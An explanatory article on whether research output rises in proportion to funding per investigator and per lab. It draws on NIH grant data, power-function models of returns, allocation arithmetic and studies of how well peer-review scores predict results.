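# Diminishing returns to research funding per investigator and per lab

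## What a return to research funding is and how it is measured

The return to research funding is the scientific output, usually papers and citations, that a given sum of money produces. Returns diminish when a laboratory's output grows by a smaller proportion than its budget. This matters to any agency with a fixed sum to hand out, because it must choose between, for example, a laboratory that already has two grants and one that has none.

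In a January 2015 post on the *Scientific Productivity* page of the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), its director, Jon Lorsch, wrote that when one investigator gets a third grant, another productive scientist loses their only grant, or a promising newcomer cannot start a laboratory. NIGMS is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal funder of biomedical research. NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) addressed the same trade-off, inviting comment on a proposed cap of two, three or four simultaneous grants per scientist. NIH estimated that a cap of two would free $3.53 billion, enough for 5,230 more grants. In August NIH (2026) was still considering nearly 3,300 responses.

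### Who holds the grants

The principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who leads a project and is responsible for it. Under NIH's *Definition of Terms*, the applicant organisation, typically a university, designates the PI and may name several to share the role. The money goes to the organisation, so "a PI's funding" means the money it receives for work that the PI directs. In this literature, a laboratory means the PI and the postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and technicians who work under the PI. Some researchers measure its size by headcount instead of budget. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, did so for 398 PIs in the British life sciences.

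The R01, NIH's standard grant for an independent project, pays for a single defined piece of research, including the salaries of the PI and staff. According to NIH's *Research Project (R01)* page, the budget generally has no cap, and a grant runs for one to five years, after which the PI can compete to renew it. The average R01 or equivalent was $664,005 in fiscal year 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). That was 9.5% more than the year before, probably partly because NIH paid several years of funding up front on more awards.

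R01s make up most of a wider class called research project grants (RPGs). This class includes more than fifty NIH grant codes, from the Small Grant (R03) to multi-project awards such as the P01, and received $26.5 billion in 2025. Because RPGs vary so much in size, the number of grants is only a rough measure of funding. About 750 of the responses to the 2026 proposal asked NIH to consider capping dollars instead of the number of grants.

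Dollar thresholds from different studies have to be converted to the same basis, either direct or total costs, before they can be compared. Direct costs are those that a university can assign to a particular project, such as a technician's wages. Indirect costs, or overhead, cover shared expenses such as buildings and administration. Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, puts a dollar of direct costs at about $1.50 in total, so NIH spends around $600,000 a year on a laboratory with $400,000 in direct costs.

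NIH funding is distributed very unevenly. In fiscal year 2020, NIH supported 34,936 PIs through research project grants (RPGs), and two thirds of them held a single grant, according to *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* (Lauer and Roychowdhury, 2021). The best-funded 1%, 349 people, received a median of $4.8 million, against $0.4 million for everyone else, and together received close to a tenth of the total. The share of PIs with three or more RPGs rose from about 4% in 1995 to about 11% in 2020, calculated from the paper's counts, and NIH puts it at 10.7% for 2025.

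Funding looks even more concentrated in Quebec than at NIH. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, traced the grants of 12,720 researchers from 1998 to 2012. About 20% of the researchers in health and in the social sciences held 80% of the money, as did 25% of those in the natural sciences and engineering. Some of the difference from NIH arises because the Quebec figures include researchers without grants, a fifth of the total, whereas the NIH figures leave out unsuccessful applicants.

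### Average and marginal returns

The average return is total output divided by total funding. The marginal return is the extra output from one more dollar or one more grant. Wahls reports that a PI's first R01, at $200,000 a year in direct costs, yields about five papers during the funding period, and that a third R01 of the same size yields about one more. The table below uses those two figures and assumes that the second grant adds three papers.

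| R01s held | Total papers | Average return (papers per grant) | Marginal return (papers from the latest grant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The laboratory with three grants averages a respectable three papers per grant, but the last column shows that the third grant adds only one. A funder deciding on the third grant needs this marginal figure. The average can stay high long after the marginal return has fallen sharply, because it includes the papers from the more productive early grants.

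Economists say funding grows at the *intensive margin* when researchers who already have money get more, and at the *extensive margin* when researchers who had none get some. In the table, $200,000 a year buys one paper as a third grant (the intensive margin) and five as a first grant (the extensive margin). That comparison holds only if the newcomer performs as well as the typical holder of a first R01. NIH funded 13.0% of RPG applications in 2025, so there are many candidates, but it is unclear whether those it turned down would have done as well.

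Laboratories also differ in how much they produce with the same budget. If one laboratory produces five times as many papers as the laboratory in the table at every level of funding, its third grant yields five papers, the same number the laboratory in the table gets from its first. The funder then has no reason to prefer one grant over the other.

In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) tried to measure gaps in productivity between researchers without counting papers. Their survey asked professors at roughly 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money, on the reasoning that someone who expects to turn money into knowledge efficiently will give up more salary for it. The median answer was 10 cents per dollar. Within broad fields, the researcher at the 90th percentile was estimated to be about 52 times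 as productive as the one at the 10th, well above the fivefold gap discussed earlier. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that reallocating the existing money and research time could raise total output by about 160%, a gain that would otherwise take a budget some 40% larger. These numbers rest on hypothetical choices and on researchers' beliefs about themselves, and the economists treat them as plausible upper bounds. Even a much smaller spread, though, would mean that a funder considering a third grant has to ask which researcher would receive it, because evidence that an extra dollar does good on average across all researchers does not show where to put it.

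### The power function and its exponent

A table of three grants is easy to read. For thousands of researchers with budgets of every size, analysts need a formula that sums up the whole curve. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, a study of Canadian university scientists, used a power function:

output = a × F^b

F is the researcher's funding over some period. The constant a sets the general level of output, so it differs between equally funded laboratories of different ability. The exponent b is the elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when funding rises by one percent.

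What b means is easiest to see by doubling the budget, which multiplies output by 2^b:

- With b = 0.5, output rises by only 41%, and output per dollar falls by 29%. Any b between 0 and 1 means diminishing returns, and it favours what Fortin and Currie call "many small" grants over "few big" ones.
- With b = 1, output doubles too. Output per dollar is the same for large and small grants.
- With b = 1.2, output rises by 130%. Returns are increasing, and a big laboratory gets more out of each dollar than a small one.

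The exponent also determines how the marginal return compares with the average return. The average return is a × F^(b−1). Differentiating output with respect to F gives the marginal return, a × b × F^(b−1), which is b times the average. At b = 0.5, the next dollar produces half as much as the laboratory's average dollar. Mongeon and colleagues cite an analysis of 720 American bioscientists in which a 10% larger budget was associated with 7.5% more articles. This is an elasticity of about 0.75, which implies that the marginal dollar produced about three quarters as much as the average one.

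To estimate b, analysts take logarithms of both sides, which turns the curve into a straight line:

log(output) = log(a) + b × log(F)

Each researcher is a point on a plot of log output against log funding, and b is the slope of the regression line through the points. Suppose the line passes through 4 papers at $100,000 and 20 papers at $1 million. Funding has risen tenfold, which is 1 unit on a base-10 log scale, and output has risen fivefold, which is 0.70 of a unit, so b is 0.70. A 45-degree line (with the same scale on both axes) would mean b = 1, or constant returns; a flatter line means diminishing returns and a steeper one increasing returns. Taking logs also keeps the few researchers with enormous budgets or publication lists from dominating the fit.

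The choice between direct and total costs affects b less than it affects dollar thresholds. If every university charged the same overhead rate, switching from direct to total costs would multiply every F by the same number, which would shift the line sideways without changing its slope.

Because the formula has a single value of b, it assumes that the same percentage change in funding produces the same percentage change in output for a laboratory with $50,000 as for one with $5 million. When b is positive, the curve always rises, so it cannot show output levelling off or falling. For this reason, both Canadian teams also drew locally fitted curves, which follow the data within each range of funding and can change slope from one range to the next.

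Economists call the logarithmic equation a Cobb-Douglas production function with money as its only input, though the usual version has more than one. In the model that Bertolotti and colleagues use, output depends on funding and on the researcher's own time, and doubling both doubles output. Doubling the money alone does not, because the researcher still has the same number of hours. So b can be below 1 for money even when returns to money and time together are constant.

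### What counts as output

The simplest measure is the number of papers a researcher publishes in a set period, or the number that acknowledge a particular grant. Citation counts measure how often later articles refer to those papers; Fortin and Currie excluded researchers' citations of their own work. Field-normalised citations correct for differences in citation rates between fields and for the extra time older papers have had to collect citations. Mongeon and colleagues divide each paper's citations by the average for papers of the same sub-discipline and year, so a score of 2 means twice the average. Highly cited papers are those above a set threshold, which was the top 10% of their sub-discipline in Mongeon and colleagues' Quebec study and roughly the top 5% in Fortin and Currie's.

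These measures can give different values of b. The Quebec team's normalised score is an average per paper, so its slope measures how the standing of a typical paper changes with funding, whereas the slope for papers measures how their number changes. If a laboratory's budget doubled and it published twice as many papers of the same average standing, b would be 1 for the number of papers and 0 for the normalised score.

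### Three questions that need separate answers

Measuring how a laboratory's output changes with its budget would ideally involve following the same group as its money rises or falls, and counting all of its funding. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, separates returns to a specific grant from returns to a researcher's total funding, because a PI's other grants can affect what any one of them produces. The way returns change with the size of a laboratory is also a poor guide to how they change with the size of a university. The review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* sorts its papers by the unit they examined. Of 13 papers that reached one overall verdict on universities or research institutes, nine found that larger ones were more productive for their size. Of six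 such papers on individual PIs, only one found a similar advantage of size.

To find out whether the same total would produce more if spread over more laboratories, the funder has to compare the marginal return at the laboratory that gives up a grant with the marginal return at the one that receives it. The shape of one laboratory's curve is not enough for this comparison, and the second laboratory may have no record of funded work from which to estimate its return.

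Increasing a whole field's budget is a different problem, because the total is no longer fixed. If the new money pays for new laboratories as good as the old ones, the field's output can keep pace with its budget even though every laboratory has a b well below 1. If capable people are scarce, and the money raises their salaries or goes to weaker projects, the field's returns fall even if each laboratory has a b of 1. NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, and more than a decade later Lorsch wrote on the NIGMS site that biomedical research had still not adjusted to what followed the doubling.

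## Why output per dollar might fall or rise as a lab grows

Diminishing returns, meaning an exponent b below 1, could come from an overstretched PI, second-choice projects or money that went to the wrong laboratory. The exponent does not identify which, and each cause would call for a different response from the funder.

### What holds a large laboratory back

A laboratory can hire more people, but it usually has only one leader. In the 2015 post on the NIGMS site, Lorsch described this as a problem of "bandwidth". One person can supervise and train only so many others, and as the group grows, the PI spends more of the week on grant applications and administration. If each new postdoc gets less guidance than the last, each probably adds less to the lab's output.

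Trainees' careers offer some indirect evidence. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, compared trainees from the largest and smallest quarters of research groups in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. A trainee counted as surviving in academia if he or she trained someone else within 25 years. In physics in 1990, 61% of trainees from small groups survived, compared with 33% from large groups, according to Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave*. Xing and colleagues suggest that trainees in large groups have to compete for the mentor's time. But the survivors from large groups later had more citations and more trainees of their own, so large groups may just select more harshly. Trainees who left academia may also have written many papers first.

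*To Apply or Not to Apply*, a survey of astronomers and psychologists, found that lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal and co-investigators spent 55. At a success rate of 20%, a lead investigator writes an average of five proposals per award, which takes 580 hours, or more than fourteen 40-hour weeks. Winning three grants at that rate would take 1,740 hours.

The fundraising burden comes from competing for money, though, rather than having it. Professors surveyed by Bertolotti and colleagues averaged 18.5 hours of research a week, plus 4.9 hours of fundraising in medicine and 6.7 in the natural sciences. In the economists' model, roughly tripling guaranteed funding led researchers to cut back on fundraising and raised total research time by about 25%. The leader of a large lab with one secure grant may therefore lose less time to fundraising than the leader of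 a smaller lab with three insecure grants.

Returns would also fall if PIs tried their best ideas first. A PI with money for one project presumably picks the most promising, and the next grant pays for the second most promising. This is hard to test because nobody sees the results of projects that PIs didn't pursue. The nearest evidence comes from *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023), an experiment that asked American professors how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work. Professors offered larger grants were more likely to say they would expand ongoing projects, while those offered smaller grants were more interested in projects further from their current work. Extra money may therefore go toward expanding existing work, although enlarging a good project can be wiser than starting a weak one. But a realistic change in a grant's design, of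 15% to 30%, shifted the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

Finally, some grants are in effect honours for past work. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, in which recognition and money go to those who already have them, beyond what their current work would justify. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that researchers whose past grants and publications were one standard deviation above average had 5% to 10% more resources, relative to the average researcher, than their productivity warranted. In such cases output per dollar falls because the funder has given the laboratory too much money, not because anything is wrong with the laboratory. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports, without endorsing it, the argument that the best researchers would have less reason to excel if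 they got about the same as everyone else. Any benefit of that kind would come before the award, so a comparison of later output with later funding would miss it.

### What a large laboratory gains

A microscope costs the same whether two people use it or ten. Suppose a laboratory has to spend a fixed sum c on equipment and a first technician before it can produce anything, and that only the money above c follows the usual power function:

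output = a × (F − c)^b

Output per dollar rises until the budget F reaches c/(1−b), where c is the fixed cost, and falls after that. With a fixed cost of $100,000, the most efficient budget is $200,000 at b = 0.5 and $400,000 at b = 0.75. Below that budget, the laboratory has increasing returns overall, even though each dollar spent after set-up produces less than the one before.

A common argument for concentrating money is that some research has very large fixed costs. Gigerenzer and colleagues give telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples. But a hundred small groups can share a telescope, so the argument supports big facilities more than big laboratories. The essay *A recipe for mediocrity and disaster, in five axioms* lists costly shared equipment among the advantages of large institutions, but it also describes a visit to one where two scientists in the same building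 did not know that their laboratories were doing the same experiment.

A larger group can also divide its labour. It can employ a statistician or a specialist technician full time, and its members can solve one another's problems without waiting for the PI. Fortin and Currie say b might exceed 1 because of such interactions among students and technicians. Kenna and Berche (2010) modelled the same idea in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*. A group of N people contains N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, so three people form 3 pairs and six people form 15. If every pair adds something, the group's total strength grows faster than its headcount. Past a certain size, people cannot keep up with all their colleagues, so the group breaks into subgroups and its strength grows roughly in line with headcount.

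Kenna and Berche fitted this model to the results of the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, the British government's periodic grading of university research. In applied mathematics, quality rose with size up to about 12 or 13 researchers and then nearly levelled off. They define critical mass as half that size, about 6, because above it a new recruit adds more to a group still below the limit than to one already past it. In physics the critical mass was about 13. Each "group" was a university's entire entry in a subject, with 19 people on average in applied mathematics, so the result applies better to departments than to one PI's laboratory. Good departments also attract staff, which would produce some of the same correlation between quality and size. The rise was gradual, and according to *Academic research groups* (2015), citation studies have found no evidence for the older notion of critical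 mass, a threshold below which research is poor and above which it is acceptable.

A big budget may also free a PI from the cycle of short grants, leaving time for a project that could fail for years before it works. When Myers and Tham varied the length of their hypothetical grants, longer grants made only tenured professors, who could not lose their jobs, more willing to take risks. Professors also put little value on extra time, with the average respondent willing to give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year.

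Navascués and Budroni (2018), in *Theoretical research without projects*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that increasing returns last over a wide range of budgets. A laboratory can vary its spending over time, so a group that has $500,000 a year but would work far better on $1 million could spend at the higher rate for half the year and close for the rest. It would then produce half the output of a million-dollar laboratory for half the money, which is constant returns. They concede that this fails when the work cannot be compressed into less time, since a thousand postdocs hired for one day would achieve very little.

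### Dividing a sum among equal researchers

Suppose a funder has a sum X and n researchers of the same ability a. Each gets X/n, and together they produce:

n × a × (X/n)^b = a × X^b × n^(1−b)

If one researcher with funding X would produce a × X^b, splitting X equally among n researchers multiplies total output by n^(1−b). Splitting it among ten researchers multiplies output by 3.2 at b = 0.5 and by 1.8 at b = 0.75, but cuts output by 40% at b = 1.22, where returns increase.

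The formula implies that splitting the money among more researchers always increases total output. At b = 0.5, ten thousand researchers would produce a hundred times as much as one researcher with the same money. This happens because a power curve with b below 1 is infinitely steep at zero, which makes the first few dollars of each grant appear extremely productive. Real projects, however, have a minimum cost. With the fixed cost c from the earlier formula, the best number of grants is X(1−b)/c. A funder with $10 million, facing a fixed cost of $100,000 and b = 0.5, should make 50 grants of $200,000. If it made 100 grants of $100,000, each laboratory would spend its whole grant on set-up and have nothing left for research.

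It is unclear how high the minimum is in practice. In Fortin and Currie's Canadian data, researchers' impact may have stayed flat below roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year, but the sample was too small to confirm a change in slope. Even if this threshold is real, it would rule out only very small grants in the fields they studied. The threshold for a clinical trial would be much higher.

### Dividing it among unequal researchers

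Now let ability differ, so that researcher i produces a_i × F_i^b. The total is at its highest when the last dollar produces the same amount everywhere. Otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar from one researcher to another. Setting every marginal return equal to a common value λ gives:

a_i × b × F_i^(b−1) = λ

F_i = (a_i × b / λ)^(1/(1−b))

Since b and λ are the same for everyone, each researcher should get money in proportion to a^(1/(1−b)). At b = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so someone twice as able should get 4 times the money. At b = 0.75 it is 4, and the same person should get 16 times the money. Diminishing returns therefore do not by themselves favour equal grants. They stop the funder from giving everything to the best researcher, but when they are mild, even a modest difference in ability justifies a very lopsided division. (If funders already behave this way, the richest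 laboratories will tend to be the ablest, which complicates any attempt to estimate b from their records.)

The table shows the funder's gain for two researchers, one twice as able as the other, with the output of an equal split set at 100.

| Division of the money | Output at b = 0.5 | Output at b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 | 100 |
| Best division (4 to 1, or 16 to 1) | 105 | 114 |
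| Everything to the abler researcher | 94 | 112 |
| Best division, but with the two researchers confused | 84 | 67 |

At b = 0.5, the ideal 4-to-1 split produces only 5% more than equal shares, while giving the larger share to the less able researcher produces 16% less. A funder would have to identify the abler researcher correctly about three times in four for the 4-to-1 split to beat equal shares on average. A less certain funder should choose a milder split, based on expected ability. If the funder has a 60% chance of being right, the expected abilities are 1.6 and 1.4, and the favoured researcher should get only about 1.3 times as much as the other.

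So the funder needs to know how much better one investigator is than another, and it needs a decent estimate of b. Errors in judging ability grow quickly because the formula raises them to the same power as ability itself. If the funder overrates someone by 10%, it gives that person 21% too much relative to the others at b = 0.5, and 46% too much at b = 0.75.

Researchers may also differ in the exponent b. Navascués and Budroni used the example of six theoretical physicists and mathematicians who had won Austria's START grant, worth up to €1.2 million over six years. They counted each person's papers in the six years before and after the award and drew a power curve through the two points. The exponents ranged from 0.14 to 0.62. On these curves, equal grants would yield about 184 papers, 81% of the 225 that the best division would produce. With a total of €100 million, equal grants would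 reach only 67% of the maximum, because researchers with high exponents make better use of large sums. The researcher who should get the largest share may therefore change as the budget grows. Two points per person are far too few to establish a curve, and Navascués and Budroni call paper counts a terrible measure, so the example illustrates the mathematics but is little evidence about Austrian science.

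Navascués and Budroni also propose a "rule of three" that doesn't require the funder to estimate anyone's ability. In each round, researchers receive money in proportion to what they produced in the last one, which over repeated rounds tends to equalise output per euro. If everyone has the same exponent b, the marginal return is the same fraction of the average return for everyone, so equalising output per euro also equalises marginal returns and leads to the best division of the money. For the six Austrians, whose exponents differed, the rule would have reached 95% of the maximum. The rule depends on a trustworthy measure of output, and a newcomer who starts with no money produces nothing and so never receives any. Results are much worse if the funder multiplies past output by past funding, as happens when reviewers treat earlier grants as a merit. Among equally able researchers, the one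 who starts slightly ahead then ends up with all the money.

In Bertolotti and colleagues' model, the division of funding that maximises output is about as unequal as the present one. The gains come mostly from giving the large budgets to different people. Those people are hard to identify, because rank, age, sex and publication record together explained little of the gap between researchers' actual budgets and the budgets that were optimal in the model.

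### What peer-review scores predict

Most funders rely on expert reviewers to judge who should get money. In June 2011 NIGMS published an analysis by its director, Jeremy Berg, of how well reviewers' scores had predicted results. It covered 789 R01 grants from fiscal year 2006, with median direct costs of $195,000. Each grant had a percentile score, with lower numbers meaning a better rank among applications. By April 2011 the grants had led to 6,554 publications with 79,295 citations.

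Berg ranked the grants from best score to worst and plotted their cumulative share of the citations. If scores were unrelated to citations, the plot would be close to a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient, which measures departure from that diagonal and is 0 when there is none, was small, at 0.096. But it was 3.5 standard deviations above what random ordering gave in simulations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Grants with nearly identical scores had very different results, and the most highly cited papers were spread fairly evenly across the range of scores. Scores were more closely related to output for renewals than for new projects, perhaps because reviewers of a renewal can see what the last grant produced.

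Berg later called the level of prediction "modest" and noted that productivity did not visibly drop even near the 20th percentile, which suggested to him that NIH was turning down a good deal of productive science. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, an analysis of 6,873 new R01s in heart research, also found a modest association, in this case with papers in the top 10% by citations.

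Larger samples have not settled how useful peer review scores are. One study of 137,215 R01s funded between 1980 and 2008 left out rejected applications because, as *Does peer review choose the best science?* explains, a grant itself raises output, which would be hard to separate from the reviewers' judgement. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. But *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), a reanalysis of the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, found that scores within this group did a poor job of distinguishing more productive grants from less productive ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues put their accuracy at 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and report that the scores were useful only in the top 2%.

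If 0.54 were the funder's chance of ranking the two researchers in the table correctly, the favoured one should get about 11% more money than the other at b = 0.5, rather than four times as much. This estimate is rough because the studies compared grants, not people. The studies also cannot show how much worse the rejected applicants would have done, and reviewers may be better at weeding out poor proposals than at ranking good ones. But once the poor proposals have been rejected, the scores give little support for large differences in funding among the remaining applicants.

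### Many attempts and expensive ones

The difficulty of predicting who will succeed is another argument for spreading money. Fortin and Currie treat each grantee as an experiment and argue that, if results vary largely by chance, funding more grantees makes it more likely that at least one will do something important. Mongeon and colleagues make the same argument based on serendipity. If each of ten laboratories has an independent 2% chance of a major discovery, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

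This arithmetic does not quite prove the case for small laboratories, because one large laboratory could run the same ten projects. If the projects were independent, it would have the same 18% chance of a discovery. The chance depends on how similar the projects are. If all ten rely on a single hunch of the PI's, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of any discovery falls to 2%. The expected number of successes is 0.2 in both cases, but ten versions of one discovery are worth much less than ten different ones. Separate PIs are more likely to have separate hunches. This is less likely if they trained together or are all trying to please the same review panel, and then a funder that doubles the number of grants gets fewer than twice as many independent attempts.

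The argument also assumes that each attempt is still serious after the money is divided. If a decisive experiment costs $5 million, a funder with $10 million can pay for two. If it instead gave a hundred laboratories $100,000 each, none could run the experiment unless they pooled their grants. Spreading money makes most sense when a small grant can pay for a complete test of an idea and the recipients would test different ideas.

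## NIH analyses of output by funding per investigator

Between 2010 and 2017, NIH staff repeatedly compared what investigators published with how much NIH money they received. People who cite these analyses often merge three different findings: lower output per dollar, a plateau in total output, and a decline in total output. Suppose a laboratory with $300,000 a year publishes nine papers and a similar one with $600,000 publishes thirteen. The richer laboratory publishes 28% fewer papers per dollar, but its second $300,000 still adds four papers. If it published only nine, output would have reached a plateau, and the extra money would add no papers. If it published seven, output would have declined, and the laboratory would publish more on half the budget.

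If a large laboratory's total output still rises with funding but its output per dollar falls, cutting its funding means losing some papers, and the funder gains only if the next recipient produces more papers than were lost. If output has reached a plateau, the cut doesn't reduce it. If output declines as funding grows, the cut would raise output even if the funder didn't spend the money elsewhere.

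### The 2010 analyses

Berg published the first of these analyses in September 2010, while he was director of NIGMS. According to NIGMS (2010), his sample was 2,938 scientists who had an R01 or a P01 from the institute in fiscal year 2006. Berg added up the direct costs of each investigator's R01 and P01 funding from all of NIH that year. He then counted the papers from 2007 to mid-2010 that new NIH software had linked to those grants, and averaged the impact factors of the journals that published them. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive in a year. Berg used impact factors instead of the papers' own citation counts because those counts depend heavily on a paper's age.

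The median investigator had $220,000 a year, six papers and an average impact factor of 5.5. Berg grouped the investigators by funding and plotted the median for each group. Both papers and impact factor rose with funding up to a peak at around $700,000, more than three times the median budget. The peak was close to the $750,000 threshold above which the institute already required special approval from its advisory council for a further grant, according to NIGMS's *Moving Further Afield* (2016).

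Cook and colleagues describe the plot as showing a decline in both papers and impact factor above about $750,000. Berg himself was more cautious, writing in a follow-up on the NIGMS site that November that output did not rise linearly with funding but "appeared to reach a plateau".

The follow-up analysis plotted each investigator separately instead of grouping them into bins. The correlation between funding and number of papers was only 0.14, so a straight line would account for about 2% of the variation in papers. The correlation is low partly because it measures how well a straight line fits, which understates a relationship that levels off, and partly because fields differ in how often people publish. Even so, funding was a very poor predictor of how many papers a particular laboratory would produce. The smooth rise in the binned medians hid very large differences in output between investigators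 with the same funding.

Berg called the work preliminary and said readers should view it "with some skepticism". He was worried about the measures of output, the difficulty of matching papers to grants and the omission of funding from outside NIH. An investigator with a large foundation grant, for example, would look more productive per dollar than he or she was. Berg also compared one year's funding with several years' papers, so someone between grants in 2006 would appear to have a small laboratory.

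Berg also counted grants instead of dollars. Mairesse and colleagues report in *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* that investigators with one NIH grant had a median of 11.5 papers and those with two had 23.5. The second grant was associated with 12 more papers, at least as many as the first, so returns did not diminish until the third grant. The third, fifth and sixth grants each added considerably fewer than 11.5 papers. These counts are not comparable with the median of six papers in the September analysis. As Mairesse and colleagues point out, the comparison also ignores the size of the grants, and an investigator's total funding changes with the number of grants.

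### Lorsch and the 2016 re-analysis

Lorsch, who succeeded Berg as director, used these results in arguing publicly for smaller laboratories. In his January 2015 post for NIGMS, he wrote that large budgets do not, on average, give the best returns in basic science. He acknowledged that some work, such as clinical trials, can need large teams. He relied on the 2010 analysis and on later studies of other funders, including Fortin and Currie's.

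Lorsch is also the source of the estimate that a first R01 yields five papers and a third yields one. Wahls concludes from it that about 80% of the money in a third grant is unproductive, compared with what an unfunded investigator could do with it. One extra paper is a poor return on $200,000 a year, but total output still rises, so the estimate implies falling returns, not a plateau or a decline in output.

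In 2016 Lorsch and two colleagues, Basson and Dorsey, repeated the analysis on investigators who held an NIGMS P01 or R01-equivalent grant in fiscal year 2010. An NIGMS post that July described several changes to the method. They averaged each investigator's funding over 2009 to 2011, which reduces the distortion from temporary gaps between grants. They also included center grants, which support large shared programs. Because many of these grants have no clear internal divisions, the team assigned the whole budget to the lead investigator, along with every paper that acknowledged the grant. Assigning the budget without the papers would have made center leaders' output look too low for their funding.

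According to Mairesse and colleagues, publications rose with funding up to $300,000 a year and then stopped rising. Average citations per paper stayed constant or fell very slightly, so higher citation rates did not compensate for the lack of additional papers. Wahls describes the result slightly differently, writing that output tapers off above $300,000 in direct costs and diminishes further after that, "with only small discontinuous increase above $500,000". This could mean that output falls or that the gains get smaller, but even a small increase above $500,000 does not fit a steady decline. The 2016 analysis is therefore the best evidence in the NIH series for a plateau or near-plateau.

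If output stops rising at $300,000, output per dollar peaks at or below that amount. A lab with $600,000 would then produce half as much per dollar as one with $300,000.

The 2016 plateau is hard to reconcile with Berg's count of grants. Two typical R01s provide about $400,000 a year in direct costs, which is already past the plateau, yet in Berg's data investigators with two grants published twice as much as those with one. The way the teams counted papers may explain part of the discrepancy. Wahls says the 2016 team used "grant-weighted" publications, which presumably divides the credit for a paper among the grants it acknowledges. If large laboratories collaborate more, dividing the credit would lower their totals more than those of small laboratories.

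### The NIH-wide analysis of 2017

Michael Lauer, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, and four colleagues carried out the next analysis, which covered investigators across NIH instead of those at one institute. They measured output by the relative citation ratio, NIH's own version of field-normalised citations. They related this output to total costs in dollars and to an index that gives each grant points according to how much of the investigator's time the research requires. NIH briefly proposed to cap investigators' scores on this index.

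Wahls reports that the return on an additional dollar was highest at about $400,000 a year in total costs, almost exactly what the median investigator received. At $200,000 and at $800,000, the return was 25% to 40% of that maximum. The result was similar whether Lauer's team measured an investigator's best paper, median paper or yearly total weighted by citations. Returns also diminished within individual NIH institutes, among "elite" investigators, and in both human and non-human research.

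The marginal return on funding peaks at $400,000, which Wahls calls the "sweet spot". Output per dollar is still rising at that point, because an average rises as long as the next dollar yields more than the average so far. The table assumes that the marginal return starts at zero, is a third of its maximum (the middle of Wahls's range) at both $200,000 and $800,000, and changes in a straight line between the points.

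| Annual funding (total costs) | Return on the next dollar (maximum = 100) | Average return on all dollars so far |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 33 | 17 |
| $400,000 | 100 | 42 |
| $660,000 | 57 | 56 |
| $800,000 | 33 | 54 |

On these assumptions, output per dollar peaks at about $660,000, and a laboratory with $800,000 would produce 30% more than two equally able laboratories with $400,000 each. A higher return on the first dollars would change these figures somewhat, but the larger laboratory would still be more efficient.

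Moving money away from the richest laboratories would still make sense. Above $800,000 each dollar yields 33 or less, whereas a new laboratory of equal ability with $400,000 would yield an average of 42, a gain of at least a quarter. That gain is far smaller than the peak of the curve would suggest, and giving fewer new laboratories $660,000 each would do better. Carl Bergstrom of the University of Washington made a related criticism in Calling Bullshit's *The NIH's "Rule of 21"* (2017), that NIH seemed too concerned with marginal returns and not enough with average ones. His main objection was that the curve compares different investigators, so it cannot show what would happen if any one of them received more money.

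Mairesse and colleagues also see a problem with the logarithmic scales on which Lauer's team plotted the results. Suppose the slope b is 1.5 for small laboratories and 1.2 for larger ones. The larger laboratories get more from each dollar, because b is still above 1, but the line flattens as funding rises, and a reader might mistake this for diminishing returns.

The bend also does not show that marginal returns eventually turn negative. In Wahls's account, the return on the next dollar at $800,000 is low but clearly above zero, so output is still rising there. The 2017 analysis supports falling marginal returns above the median budget, but not a plateau at that level. Its result at $800,000 also contradicts the 2016 plateau, which began at roughly $450,000 in total costs.

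Mairesse and colleagues studied 240 PIs with 1,544 public grants at a small, highly selective American university between 2000 and 2010. After adjusting for lasting differences between the PIs, they estimated an elasticity of 0.33 for the number of papers, so doubling a PI's funding was associated with about 26% more papers and a drop of about 7% in the average impact factor of the journals. They also looked for a decline in output at high levels of funding and found no sign of one. However, the university hires very accomplished researchers, and less accomplished ones might handle a large budget worse.

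*The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022), a later study of NIH-funded laboratories, also found that extra money brings more papers without improving the average paper, whose relative citation ratio stayed essentially flat as funding rose. The best paper from a better-funded laboratory did score higher. But this link held for funding received after the paper as well as before it, which suggests that it arises more because strong papers attract funding than because funding produces them.

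### Studies of single grants

Other NIH analyses compared grants instead of investigators. NIH Extramural Nexus' *Citations Per Dollar as a Measure of Productivity* (2017) covered 37,909 R01s that NIH first funded between 2000 and 2010. It compared each grant's field-normalised citations with its total cost over its whole life, in 2015 dollars. More than 95% of the grants cost between $1 million and $10 million. Within that range, the plot of citations against cost on logarithmic scales was close to a straight line with a slope below 1.

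The analysts used a locally fitted curve, which would have shown a plateau if there had been one. The result is fairly clear evidence that, across grants, output per dollar falls as funding increases but total output keeps rising. It is weaker evidence about laboratory size, because an R01 can cost $4 million either because it pays for a big team or because NIH has renewed it several times. Studies involving human subjects also cost more and received fewer citations per dollar than other research. Mixing the two kinds of study could make returns appear to diminish even if they were constant within each kind.

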